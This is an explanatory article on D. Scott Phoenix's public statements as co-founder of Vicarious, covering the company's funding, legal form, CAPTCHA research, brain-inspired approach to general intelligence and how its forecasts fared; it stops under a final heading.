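# D. Scott Phoenix's public statements on artificial general intelligence as co-founder of Vicarious

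## Vicarious and how Phoenix presented it to investors and the press

D. Scott Phoenix founded the artificial intelligence company Vicarious with the neuroscientist Dileep George in 2010 and ran it until Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022. Vicarious set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Phoenix more often called it human-level AI. He contrasted it with narrow AI, which handles one or a few tasks and fails at others. His examples of narrow AI in the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015) were IBM's Watson, Apple's Siri and Google's self-driving car. From about 2012 the dominant method in the field was deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Vicarious instead tried to model the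 neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, which Phoenix credited with learning and reasoning.

Phoenix started his first company at 16, according to Sue Heilbronner, an executive coach who interviewed him for a podcast. His World Economic Forum biography lists a degree in computer science and entrepreneurship from the University of Pennsylvania, and roles as head of Frogmetrics, a start-up that went through the Y Combinator incubator in 2008, and as entrepreneur in residence at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. George came from Numenta, another research-heavy AI company he had helped found.

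The earliest coverage almost certainly refers to Phoenix as Scott Brown. Bloomberg TV's *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems* (2011), a transcript of a joint interview from that February, names Brown as George's co-founder, while later accounts list only George and Phoenix as founders. The boldest claim in the interview, that the technology would be "bigger than the Internet", was George's. Phoenix talked about a vision system that could recognise objects in photographs and videos, and about the industries that might buy one.

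### The money

Phoenix would not tell Bloomberg how much the first backers had put in, only that it was less than $10 million. He said AI companies were cheap because their main cost was researchers. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the 2010 round raised $1.2 million from a group that included a fund run by Peter Thiel, the PayPal founder and early Facebook investor. It reported that a 2012 round raised $15 million from investors including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

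In March 2014, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher joined in a $40 million investment that made the company famous. The Washington Times (2014) reported the investment, citing the Journal. Within weeks Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, Janus Friis of Skype and Marc Benioff of Salesforce added more. Phoenix would not tell TechCrunch how much, but he said it was not "angel-sized", meaning it was larger than the cheques individuals usually write to young companies. Without that money, the rounds up to then total about $56 million, so around $60 million is a reasonable estimate for mid-2014. In November the venture arm of ABB, a maker of industrial robots, led another $12 million round, according to the funding database StartupIntros (2014). Mangalindan (2015) gave the total as $70 million in *In development*, a profile of the company for Fortune two months later.

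After that, the reported funding totals differ. In 2017 Khosla Ventures led a $50 million round. Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* (2017) put the total raised at $122 million, while the data firm PitchBook put it at $138 million. Vicarious (2020) claimed over $150 million in March 2020. By the time of the sale the company's figure was over $250 million, which Phoenix's later biographies repeat. If both of the company's totals are right, it raised about $100 million in its last two years, after it had begun to sell robot lines. Its 2021 investors were therefore backing a somewhat different business from the one its 2014 investors had backed.

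Most of the recorded reasons for investing come from Phoenix rather than the investors. In 2011, Bloomberg's presenter asked him whether so many Facebook people had invested because Facebook could use the software. He thought it would be valuable there, given the number of photographs on the site, but doubted that this was their motive. He said the backers were "passionate about technology that has the potential to create transformative change". He later said in ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* that the investors understood AI to be the next fundamental technology, on a level with the car, the telephone and the personal computer or "far bigger". Joe Lonsdale, whose firm Formation 8 led the 2014 round, gave a more commercial reason, that companies that pioneer a fundamental breakthrough often come to define whole industries.

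These are all reasons to want a stake in human-level AI if somebody builds it, and none of them concerns whether this team's method worked. The famous investors' involvement is weak evidence about the technology, because a small chance of a very large return can justify an investment of a few million dollars for a very rich person. A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that Zuckerberg's investment was personal and had nothing to do with plans to use the software at Facebook.

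### One problem instead of many

Phoenix explained more than once why he chose to work on AI. In Freethink's *Five insights*, a set of interview outtakes, he recalled being in the shower at about 20, ranking the things he could do with his life by the joy they would bring. It occurred to him that the first human-level AI "would be the last invention anyone would need to create". He made the same argument to Heilbronner in terms of efficiency, saying that whoever builds it has "solved all the other problems", because the AI can then help with any problem a human could solve. The venture firm Fifty Years, which later hired him, described his reasoning as a search for the idea with the highest ratio of reward to effort.

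This argument for the importance of AGI is hard to fault, provided the machine really does everything a person does. But to justify starting a company, it would also have to account for the effort side of the ratio, since a problem whose solution solves all others may also be harder than all the others. Phoenix saw that he needed an answer. He told Freethink that he had asked himself whether he was 100 or 500 years too early. He decided he was not, because several things had come together: more computing power, better imaging of brain tissue, more data, experienced people and available capital.

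George had made the same case more briefly to Bloomberg in 2011, when he said that investors would not have opened the door five or ten years earlier. But more computing power and data were available to every group working on AI, and they helped deep learning most because it depends on both. Only one item on Phoenix's list, the growing knowledge of the brain, favoured Vicarious in particular. Phoenix knew this was the company's edge, and described Vicarious to ZDNet as "arbitrage" between what neuroscientists had found out and what machine learning researchers were using. He said much of the AI at Facebook and Google went back to the neuroscience of the 1970s.

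### Research first, products as exhaust

In the middle of the decade, Phoenix told investors not to expect a product soon. ZDNet, reporting after total funding had reached $70 million, wrote that Vicarious planned no product for the next year, or even for five years, and that its first full product might not come until 2031. The 2031 date was the reporter's, but Phoenix also treated products as secondary. He said anything the company shipped would be "a side effect of the research", pieces that it could "slice off and license", and that such products did not drive the work. Peter High (2016), in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, reported that Phoenix called them "exhaust".

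The comparison to exhaust implies that research toward general AI yields useful by-products without extra effort, so investors get something along the way and researchers lose no time. The idea had some support, since Samsung, Wipro and ABB had all invested, and Phoenix told ZDNet that such partners made sense because smarter robots and devices were much nearer than general AI.

By 2017 Phoenix's account had changed. He told Axios that Vicarious had always planned to build commercial products, and that the new $50 million would be enough to bring one to market. "From the very beginning," he said, the founders had named things to which they could apply AI. The Bloomberg interview partly supports this, since in 2011 he presented the vision system as a component with uses in healthcare, manufacturing and retail. His 2017 account is harder to reconcile with what he told ZDNet. Vicarious could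 have planned products from the start without letting them steer its research, but if Phoenix expected to reach the market on current funding, he was no longer asking for the patience he had asked for two or three years earlier.

He also conceded to Axios that to get to those applications, "you have to do a lot of applied research", which undercuts the exhaust idea. A vision model that reads distorted letters does not become a warehouse robot by itself. The company has to hire, pay and manage engineers to make the robot work, and its customers expect their lines to run on schedule.

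### The outsiders

Phoenix told listeners who found all this far-fetched that good ideas often sound that way. He told Freethink that every great company rests on a counterintuitive hypothesis. When he first heard the idea behind Airbnb, he expected the company to last about six months before a guest murdered somebody. On this view, a start-up is the natural place for a risky idea because investors will fund a hypothesis that established experts think is silly.

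The Wright brothers were his main example. He called them "crazy outcasts" who took on prestigious, well-educated and well-funded groups. In his telling, those groups wrote papers and held contests, while the brothers did neither. After they flew, they wrote to the Department of Defense, which replied "No you didn't" and never bothered to look. His account is imprecise in places. The department at the time was the War Department, and experts already knew of the brothers, since Wilbur Wright had lectured to the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago in 1901, two years before the first powered flight.

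The larger problem is selection bias. People remember the outsiders who turned out to be right and forget the inventors whose machines never flew, so being disbelieved is not evidence for or against a group's ideas. Phoenix partly acknowledged this when he said that such groups are "either brilliant or they're crazy", and sometimes both.

The Wright brothers' role also didn't suit Vicarious very well, because in that story the Wrights' rivals had the money, and Phoenix had backing from Zuckerberg, Musk and Bezos. Fifty Years has since written that no one was funding AI companies when Phoenix began. He did start before deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, but Thiel's fund backed Vicarious in its first year, and in February 2011 George said on television that it was the right time for such investments.

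### Social good before returns

In the introduction to his 2016 interview, which ran in Forbes, High mentioned Vicarious's decision "to prioritize social good over investor returns" and Phoenix's reasons why more companies should do the same. Phoenix told Heilbronner there was a "moral imperative" to build human-level AI, because things go wrong every day that smart machines could prevent. ZDNet reported that the company "isn't registered as a for-profit" and presented this as a further sign of its investors' patience.

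That last point is misleading. The company's legal name was Vicarious FPC, Inc., according to the Department of Labor's *Form 5500* (2023) for its staff retirement plan. The California Legislature (2011) used "FPC" for "flexible purpose corporation", a new type of company, and Vicarious was a San Francisco firm, so the letters almost certainly mean the same here. The founders cannot have started with this form in 2010, because it did not exist until January 2012. They had adopted it by March 2014, when newspapers were using the name.

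A flexible purpose corporation is a for-profit company that has shareholders and a board and pays tax like any other business. Its articles must also name a "special purpose", which can be a charitable activity or a good effect on its workers, the community or the environment. *California Adopts Two New Corporate Forms to Advance Social Benefits* (2011), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, whose lawyers helped to draft the bill, sets out these terms. The text of the law, in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011), allows "the community and society" as a purpose, which is broad enough to cover almost any plan for human-level AI.

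The resulting duties are light. Directors "may consider" the special purpose when they make decisions and give it whatever weight they think right. Members of the public cannot sue if the company neglects it, since the directors answer only to the company and its shareholders. Each year the board must publish an account of what it did for the purpose and what it spent, but shareholders can waive that duty if there are fewer than 100 of them. The form mainly protects directors, giving them written permission to pursue social aims that, in an ordinary California corporation, could expose them to a shareholder claim if they sacrificed returns too far.

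The one real protection for the special purpose was that the company needed the votes of two-thirds of the shares in every class to change it materially, to drop it and become an ordinary corporation, or to merge into a company without the same purpose. But the shareholders who held those votes included the investors whose returns were supposed to come second. California later tightened the rules a little. According to Adler & Colvin's *Goodbye Flexible Purpose Corporation Hello Social Purpose Corporation*, a second law renamed the form and required directors to consider the purpose, though still only as they deemed relevant.

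So the legal form allowed Phoenix to put social good first but did very little to require it. This stance was also common in the field. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found that most corporate AGI projects did not list profit among their published goals, though many presumably seek it anyway.

### Nothing to see

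Reporters liked the investors and the ambition, but Vicarious disclosed little about itself. Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming*, on the 2014 funding round, called the company "relatively vague about what it does". Vicarious would not give the Journal its exact address, for fear of spies and hackers. Two years later, the headline of an MIT Technology Review profile still described the company as "secretive". Bio-IT World's *Inside Vicarious the Secretive AI Startup Bringing Imagination to Computers* (2016) pointed its readers to that profile.

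In 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites used to tell people from programs, and in 2017 it showed a program that played Atari games. Between such demonstrations, outsiders had little evidence for judging its progress. The company told ZDNet that it used measures common among AI researchers, but also in-house data sets and tests, which nobody else could check. After hearing from Phoenix about robots that might treat Ebola patients, Mangalindan wrote that such scenes were far from becoming real, "if they ever do at all."

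Doubts about Vicarious had grown stronger by 2017, when Axios found "plenty of skeptics". Some saw the shortage of published papers as a red flag, while others pointed to seven years of work without a product. Phoenix's Wright brothers analogy fails most plainly here, because the officials in his story refuse to look at a machine that flies, whereas the journalists who came to Vicarious were willing to look and the company showed them very little. By 2020 Vicarious could list work in *Science*, *Science Robotics* and the main AI conferences, which greatly weakened the complaint about papers. The complaint about products lasted until the company introduced its robots.

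### Robots, and the sale

Phoenix told Axios in 2017 that Vicarious was "on the cusp" of field tests with customers. He said the technology would be "super general and adaptable", so that a robot that had learned to pick up one object could use the skill in similar tasks. The title of Vicarious' *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* (2020), a reposted report on the funding round, suggests that the new lead investor valued the technology's ability to handle uncertainty.

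In March 2020 Vicarious announced that its first robot lines were running for several companies in North America. The robots packed dog toys and make-up, put components on circuit boards, stacked boxes on pallets and tended metalworking machines. Pitney Bowes and Sephora were among the first customers. Customers took out short subscriptions instead of buying the robots, and paid by the number of parts produced. This suited manufacturers who change their products every season and cannot justify buying a machine whose price assumes 17 years of use. Phoenix had therefore kept his word about reaching the market, but it is doubtful that the $50 million was enough, since by Axios's count the company had taken in at least another $28 million by then.

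Vicarious kept AGI in its pitch. The same announcement opens its history with "We founded Vicarious to build the first artificial general intelligence", and the podcaster Justin Kan, in *Scott Phoenix*, introduced the company as dedicated both to AGI and to "a new golden age of robotics". But the role of its products changed. The company's home page, *Intelligent automation shouldn’t be a dream*, showed a roadmap from industrial applications through AI for robots and general-purpose robots to human-level AI. The page also listed SpaceX, which launches satellites on the way to Mars, and Amazon, which began as a bookshop, as comparisons. In both, the first product pays for the next step and gives the company the experience to take it. This is a more conventional business plan than the exhaust theory, and probably a better one, but it makes the research depend on selling robot time, which Phoenix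 had told ZDNet would not happen.

High counted 30 people at Vicarious in 2016. Its retirement plan had 175 active members at the start of 2022 and two by the end of that year, because Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, had bought the business. The American Bazaar reported that the sale took place in April 2022 at an undisclosed price, so it is unclear whether the backers recovered their $250 million, let alone made a large profit. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* described what Intrinsic had bought in terms of palletising, picking and packing.

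The division of the staff is more telling than the price. Phoenix went to Intrinsic with a group of engineers, roboticists and business people, while George took a smaller team to DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research laboratory, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*. Robotics, which had been a side effect, was now the larger part of the company, and the outsiders at Vicarious now worked for one of the well-funded groups. The sale could still serve the original aim, since DeepMind was also pursuing general intelligence and had far more money for it. But it ended Vicarious as an independent attempt after twelve years, well short of the time horizon Phoenix had asked investors to accept.

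Phoenix became Intrinsic's chief product officer and chief revenue officer, according to Intrinsic's *D. Scott Phoenix*. He worked on merging the businesses for about a year, then left for Fifty Years, where he now backs companies. Intrinsic has since joined Google and will use its Gemini models, according to *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google*. Gemini is built with deep learning, which Vicarious had set out to improve on.

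## What Phoenix meant by general intelligence and how he said it would be built

Phoenix thought the term "AI" had lost most of its meaning. He told High in 2016 that people stop calling something AI once it works, and that a company can put the label on almost any product, even a spam filter. Vicarious therefore used its own definition. Phoenix said the company was trying to write a program that "learns the same concepts and has the same ..." as a person if it is given "the same sensory experiences that a human being has from birth to adulthood".

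Under this definition, the program must be able to do what an adult can do, and it must learn to do so from roughly what a person sees, hears and touches while growing up. Phoenix had told ZDNet much the same, describing a system that could do the full range of human tasks "using the same training data that humans get". The limit on the system's experience is unusual, because most definitions of AGI cover only what the system can do.

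At other times he stressed one condition or the other. When Vicarious (2013) announced that its software could read CAPTCHAs, Phoenix said the software did so with "relatively minuscule amounts of data and computing power", and that this brought it closer to actual brains. In an interview for PBS's *The Futurists* (2018), he left data out of his description of AGI. He said existing AI compares whatever it is given with a big set of data, whereas AGI could reason about cause and effect, come up with new ideas, imagine many possible futures and act on what it imagined.

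A reader could use Phoenix's definitions to argue either that large language models are already AGI or that nobody has built it yet. Under the 2016 definition, a large language model fails regardless of its abilities, because it learned mostly from text instead of the senses and needed thousands of times more language than a person. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 200 million words by the age of 18, while large models train on trillions. If the test is learning from few examples, the model fails during training but often passes in use, since it can pick up a new task from two or three examples in a prompt. Under the 2018 definition, it passes if it reasons about causes and has new ideas. By 2026 the best models do, most visibly in mathematics, where they have proved theorems that people had not.

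The 2016 definition is the best guide to Vicarious's research, which was largely about learning from little data. It fits less well with Phoenix's reason for wanting AGI, the "last invention" argument, which depends only on what the machine can do. A machine that could solve every problem would be just as useful if it had been trained on the whole internet.

His co-founder, Dileep George, cared less about definitions. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) pointed out that nobody needed a one-sentence definition of the iPhone to build it. They wrote that engineers work from a list of requirements and revise it as they build prototypes, and that the abilities of children can supply the list for AGI.

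### From insects to the neocortex

Phoenix never set out his case for the brain-based route in one place, but his interviews add up to an argument in five steps:

1. Existing AI is narrow in the way that an insect or a frog is narrow.
2. Evolution got from narrow to general intelligence through the mammalian neocortex, so AI needs an equivalent.
3. Most groups use artificial neural networks, which are coarse approximations of the brain and rest on old neuroscience.
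4. Newer findings therefore give a company an advantage, the "arbitrage" that Phoenix had in mind.
5. Perception is the gateway to reasoning, so vision is the place to start.

In the World Economic Forum interview, Phoenix illustrated narrow intelligence with the example of a beetle that lives in ants' nests and eats the ants. The beetle fools them by copying the sounds of a queen, although it neither looks nor behaves like one. He thought self-driving cars that got lost in parking garages had the same weakness as the ants. He told ZDNet that if Apple wanted Siri to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as IBM's Watson did, its engineers would basically have to start over.

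That was a fair description of the products of 2015, but it concerned individual programs and not the method that produced them. George and colleagues tried to address the method. They compared deep learning to evolution, which produces a specialised animal for each niche, and argued that general intelligence came from a new architecture and not from a collection of specialised circuits. The comparison works only if a network trained on a very broad range of material would still be a set of narrow responses. Their paper came out in October 2020, five months after OpenAI had described GPT-3, a single network that could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without being retrained for each task.

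The neocortex attracted Phoenix because it looks much the same throughout. He told Scientific American that the brain consists of "a simple, replicated circuit" (*Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*). If one circuit, repeated many times, handles sight, hearing and planning, there may be one general algorithm to find. This is a respectable hypothesis in neuroscience, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs a copy of that circuit. Crows, for example, have no layered neocortex, yet they use tools and solve problems that are new to them.

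The argument about old neuroscience is weaker, because the age of an idea is a poor guide to its value. Computer Vision News (2018) noted in its review of the company's own vision model that all the methods and articles behind it dated from before 2006. Neuroscience also offers far more findings than anyone can use, and many of them may only reflect the fact that brains are made of cells. George and colleagues conceded this and proposed borrowing a feature of the brain only if it matched some regularity in the world and also made learning more efficient in a computer. For example, the brain processes outlines and surfaces in partly separate streams. Natural images consist largely of smooth patches with sharp edges, and a model that separates outlines from surfaces can recognise a strangely coloured banana without having seen one before.

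Phoenix used a riddle to illustrate why he saw perception as the gateway to general intelligence. If John has hammered a nail into the wall, is the nail horizontal or vertical? He said people answer by picturing John at work, though the question sounds like a logic problem. A summary of a 2016 profile in Bio-IT World similarly described the company's hope as a leap from "processing words and symbols to comprehending the real world". Language models later took the opposite route, learning from words first. They answer the nail question easily and did not need a vision system to do so, though they may have formed something like a picture as they learned.

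### Copying flight, not birds

When PBS's presenters asked Phoenix whether he wanted to replicate the human mind, he said he didn't, just as the Wright brothers hadn't wanted to replicate birds. He said birds do many things unrelated to flying, and people feel anger and vengefulness, which a machine doesn't need in order to look for a cancer cure. He told ZDNet that Vicarious was looking for the "lift, thrust, and friction of intelligence", the few principles that make thinking work, so that it could write them as algorithms rather than build virtual neurons. George extended the comparison in a set of slides, *Working towards human-level intelligence*, where he put a kite, a glider and a wind tunnel beside the parts of a future AI system and called for "wind-tunnel style research".

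The analogy explains how a company can study the brain without simulating it, but it doesn't identify which features of the brain are essential, like wings, and which are incidental, like feathers. A supporter of deep learning could accept the analogy and reply that the essential principle is learning from errors in a large layered network, and that the anatomy of the cortex is incidental. Other researchers also used the analogy, including one who asked for "the equivalent of aerodynamics for intelligence" in an episode of PBS's *Off Book*.

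Phoenix's own candidates for the principles were feedback, imagination and embodiment. Most vision networks of the time were feedforward, meaning that information ran only from pixels to a label. In the cortex, connections run in both directions, so a guess about the whole object can change how the brain interprets a detail. He used "imagination" to mean that a system should be able to generate what it knows about, filling in the hidden part of an object or playing out a scene before it acts. He said in *Scott Phoenix on how Deepmind differs from his company* (This Week in Startups, 2016) that this focus set Vicarious apart from DeepMind. Embodiment meant learning over time by acting on the world instead of from labelled photographs.

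These were reasonable bets on questions that neuroscience had not settled and still hasn't. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024) states that it is unclear what role feedback and other recurrent connections play in interpreting what we see.

### The CAPTCHA claim of 2013

Vicarious first offered public evidence for its approach in October 2013, when it announced success rates of "up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. Phoenix contrasted this approach with Watson and deep neural networks, which in his view relied on "brute force". By the convention the company cited, a CAPTCHA is broken once a program solves 1% of the puzzles, because a spammer can keep trying. That threshold is sensible for security but far too low to support a claim about human-like perception.

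Accounts of the 90% differed. In Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs*, the founders said it was an average. The company's chart, which the Kurzweil Library (2013) reproduced, gave accuracy per character, which is a much easier standard to meet. A program that reads each letter correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole eight-letter puzzle right only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

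Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed New York University's Center for Data Science, called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". A mailing-list thread, *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013), reproduces his post and George's reply. LeCun argued that:

- only spammers and security researchers cared about CAPTCHAs, so records in the field were easy to set;
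- a company can always succeed on a data set it has put together itself;
- recognising objects in photographs is much harder, and deep learning systems at Google and Baidu already did it;
- his own group had shown a program that separated and recognised strings of characters 20 years earlier.

He told journalists to ignore start-ups that had no results on accepted benchmarks such as ImageNet, a public contest in recognising objects in photographs. He was especially wary of impressive names like "Recursive Cortical Network". He was more worried that wild claims had made support for AI collapse about four times in five decades.

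George answered that CAPTCHAs contain many of the problems that make vision hard in general. He said the software had passed 90% of 10,000 puzzles downloaded from Google's reCAPTCHA service, and he posted a link so anyone could check the data. He also objected that the letters in LeCun's old demonstration were well separated, a spacing that modern CAPTCHAs avoid.

George had the stronger argument about the data set, since the puzzles were Google's and he had shared them. But he said they were downloaded on 5 November, and he was writing in October 2013, so they were at least nearly a year old. Three days before the announcement, Google had released a new version that used house numbers from its Street View photographs, and Popular Science reported that the software could not solve these. LeCun had called Google's neural network for reading Street View house numbers far more impressive than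 anything Vicarious had shown.

He was also right that outsiders could not judge the method, because Vicarious released a video instead of a paper. George told Scientific American that publishing was "very constraining", because it makes researchers think a year ahead, and Phoenix added that Vicarious didn't want to help spammers. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor who had taught George, said the work was probably a pretty good advance but that he would need to know more. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had already received about 50 claims to have beaten it.

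### The paper of 2017

Four years later, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (*Science*, 2017) gave the details. It describes the recursive cortical network (RCN), a model that can generate images of objects as well as recognise them. George was the lead author, and Phoenix was listed last of the twelve.

CAPTCHA designers make letters touch and overlap because this creates a circular problem: a program has to know where one letter ends to recognise it, and has to recognise it to know where it ends. RCN solves both at once:

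1. Researchers show the program clean examples of single letters. It stores each letter as a hierarchy, in which short pieces of outline make up corners and curves, and these make up the whole shape. It models the surface inside the outline separately.
2. Each piece may shift a little from its usual place, so the stored A also covers a slanted or stretched A. Links between neighbouring pieces make them shift together, so that the outline bends without falling apart.
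3. Given a CAPTCHA, the program finds the edges in the image and passes this evidence up the hierarchy, which produces a list of letters that might be there.
4. It then works back down, comparing the outlines that each candidate predicts with the image. In an example from George and colleagues, some strokes look like an "m" by themselves, but "un" accounts better for the whole string, so the program drops the "m".
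5. If part of a letter is missing, the program can treat it as hidden. George's example for WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017) was an A that lacks a piece because a B stands in front of it.
6. The upward and downward passes continue until the program has a set of letters that together account for the image.

RCN put Phoenix's ideas about feedback and imagination into a working program. Its success rates were lower than the ones from 2013. A single RCN model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA puzzles, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Vicarious wrote in *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) that a model optimised for one style could reach up to 90%. The 2013 figure therefore probably came from tuned models, although George had said in the same press release that CAPTCHAs had to be solved "in a general way". People solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHA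 puzzles, according to Inside Science, so a tuned model could match them, while the general one fell about 21 points short.

The stronger result was how little training RCN needed. It learned reCAPTCHA from five clean examples of each character. The researchers compared it with a neural network that solved more of the puzzles, 89.9%, but, as GI-Radar reported, needed 2.3 million training images. When the researchers spread the letters slightly further apart, the network's accuracy dropped sharply, while RCN's held up. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, RCN beat deep networks while using 300 times less training data.

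That answered LeCun's complaint about secrecy and part of his complaint about benchmarks. The paper still dealt mainly with letters and digits, and the data sets the company listed with it did not include ImageNet. In Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*, George called the work "definitely a small step". Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told the same outlet that it showed how ideas from cognitive science and neuroscience could make machine learning more powerful. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) had already made a criticism similar to Phoenix's, arguing that deep networks differ from human intelligence in crucial ways.

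The comparison with neural networks omits that RCN needed few examples partly because its designers had built in knowledge about outlines, surfaces and objects. George called this "scaffolding" and compared it to what evolution has given the brain. It is a legitimate way to save data, but engineers must supply some of what the system would otherwise learn from examples. The built-in knowledge also limits what RCN can easily learn. George told Live Science that RCN, like people, would struggle to learn QR codes because they don't look like natural objects.

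### How the criticism of deep learning has fared

Phoenix's main prediction about method was wrong. In its 2017 post, Vicarious warned against treating deep learning's many narrow successes as progress toward general intelligence. But the general systems of 2025 and 2026 are large neural networks trained with massive amounts of data and computing power, which is almost exactly what he had dismissed as brute force. One model can now set a reminder like Siri, answer *Jeopardy!* questions like Watson, write software and describe a photograph, so developers don't have to start over for each task.

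Most websites have replaced distorted letters with picture puzzles, and *Robot Visions* (2026) shows that free, general-purpose vision models can break Google's version without any CAPTCHA training. In 2017, Vicarious used the number of examples needed for the task as its measure, and by that measure these models do better than RCN, which needed five per character. The models had already seen an enormous number of other images, but an adult who reads a new style of CAPTCHA also has decades of practice in seeing. It therefore makes sense to count general experience separately from practice at the task.

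Some of Phoenix's ideas did better than his method. Language models are generative, and they feed each word they produce back in as input for the next. Many also work through a problem at length before they answer, which at least resembles the imagination he had in mind. His belief that researchers had to take the right structure from the cortex and build it in by hand did not hold up.

The main reason is probably that RCN's kind of model is hard to train. George and colleagues admitted in 2020 that learning complex models of this type "remains a significant challenge". The 2024 review of primate vision likewise describes networks that go straight from image to label as easier to train and therefore easier to scale up. Phoenix saw the need for huge data sets as a sign that deep learning was on the wrong track. For text, that need turned out to be an expense companies could afford, because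 the data was already on the internet. RCN has found a second use in neuroscience, where *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (2025) uses it to explain the wiring of the visual cortex.

His complaint about data is the most likely to remain valid. On the rough figures above, a language model needs thousands of times more words than a teenager, and nobody has closed that gap. The closest thing to a test of his 2016 definition comes from Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. They trained neural networks on 200 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore over two years, with no labels and no built-in knowledge about objects. The best networks reached on average about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. That is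 a good result for so little experience, about 2% of the time a small child is awake in two years. It counts against the view that a network needs brain-like scaffolding to learn anything useful from a child's experience, but the networks were far from learning everything a child learns.

More recent work gives Phoenix's side some support. *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* (Brady et al., 2025) found that generative methods were significantly better at recognising new combinations of familiar things, and needed no extra data. Brady and colleagues got this result by building suitable assumptions into the part of the model that generates images and letting the model search for the best interpretation, which is close to what RCN did with letters. The advantage would matter most in robotics, where there is no equivalent of the internet to supply millions of examples of a hand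 picking up a bottle.

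## Timelines and expected benefits

Phoenix talked about human-level AI for more than a decade, but he seems never to have given a date for it in public. His co-founder, Dileep George, made the prediction most easily mistaken for his. On Bloomberg TV in February 2011, George predicted "real human-like intelligence" within about 15 years, or around 2026, "if everything goes well". Phoenix sat beside him and did not qualify the prediction.

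| Made | By | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Phoenix and George | Software recognises objects as well as a person does | 2016 |
| 2011 | George | AI revolutionises robotics | about 2021 |
| 2011 | George | Human-like intelligence | about 2026 |
| Mid-2010s | ZDNet's reporter | Vicarious launches its first full product | perhaps 2031 |
| 2016 | Phoenix | The fastest computer does more operations per second than there are neocortical neurons in all living people | 2031 |
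| About 2021 | Vicarious's home page | Robots are as common and easy to use as mobile phones | mid-2030s |

The 2016 forecast, from MIT Technology Review's profile of the company, is the only one that is Phoenix's alone, and it concerns hardware. It shares its year with ZDNet's guess about a product, but the two together are not a prediction of AGI in 2031. Phoenix came closest to giving his own timeline when he told the World Economic Forum that Vicarious was free to plan for ten years or more, though he was describing how long his investors would wait, not when he expected to succeed. His caution was reasonable, and it also helped him as a founder asking for patience, since nobody could accuse him of missing a deadline.

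### How the forecasts turned out

The founders were roughly right about object recognition, at least on the standard test of the time. In 2015 a Microsoft network got 3.6% of ImageNet's photographs wrong, compared with about 5% for a trained person on the same test. It was a deep network of the kind Vicarious hoped to replace, and such networks still failed on blurred or noisy pictures that people could easily recognize.

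George's robotics forecast was wrong. In 2021 most robots still repeated programmed movements in factories, and the more flexible lines Vicarious had installed were a small exception. Even in late 2026, when general-purpose models could control robots well enough for trials, few households owned any robot other than a vacuum cleaner.

His forecast of human-like intelligence is harder to score because the result depends heavily on the definition. By late 2026 the best models did much of the work of programmers and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they were still much worse than people at handling objects. If the test is intellectual work, George was close. He was also bolder than most experts of the time. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, the median answer was an even chance of human-level machine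 intelligence by 2040.

But George's reasoning was less accurate than his predicted date. He expected high-level intelligence to develop from vision and then from acting on the world, but AI could write proofs before it could reliably load a dishwasher.

The date ZDNet gave for a product was far too late if a robot line counts, since Vicarious had paying customers by March 2020. If the reporter meant a product with general intelligence, the prediction can't be assessed because the company was sold in 2022.

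In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked Phoenix whether AI might one day learn to improve itself and rapidly surpass human comprehension. He replied that "no great thing is ever created suddenly" and that he did not expect advances in AI to catch the industry by surprise. Progress came in many steps, but it still surprised the industry. Google declared an internal "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, even though Google researchers had invented the type of network behind it.

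### Neither 100 nor 500 years too early

Phoenix argued that the time was right to start working on artificial general intelligence. The reasons he gave Freethink were computing power, brain imaging, data, experienced people and capital. He returned to the subject in a Sunday Times podcast, *Vicarious founder Scott Phoenix*, where he discussed why he was not 500 years too early.

He was right about the timing, and four of his five reasons proved important. Companies built the AI of 2026 with huge amounts of computing power, data and money, and with people who knew how to use them. Brain imaging also advanced, and in 2024 researchers published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but no leading AI system depends on such maps.

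All five reasons on the list are favourable trends, but a trend doesn't show how much further there is to go. In 1965, when computers were also improving quickly, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person would probably exist before the end of the century. To tell whether a founder is ten years early or 100, an investor also needs an estimate of what the machine requires. Phoenix gave only the start of such an estimate, and only for computing power.

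### A thousandfold every ten years

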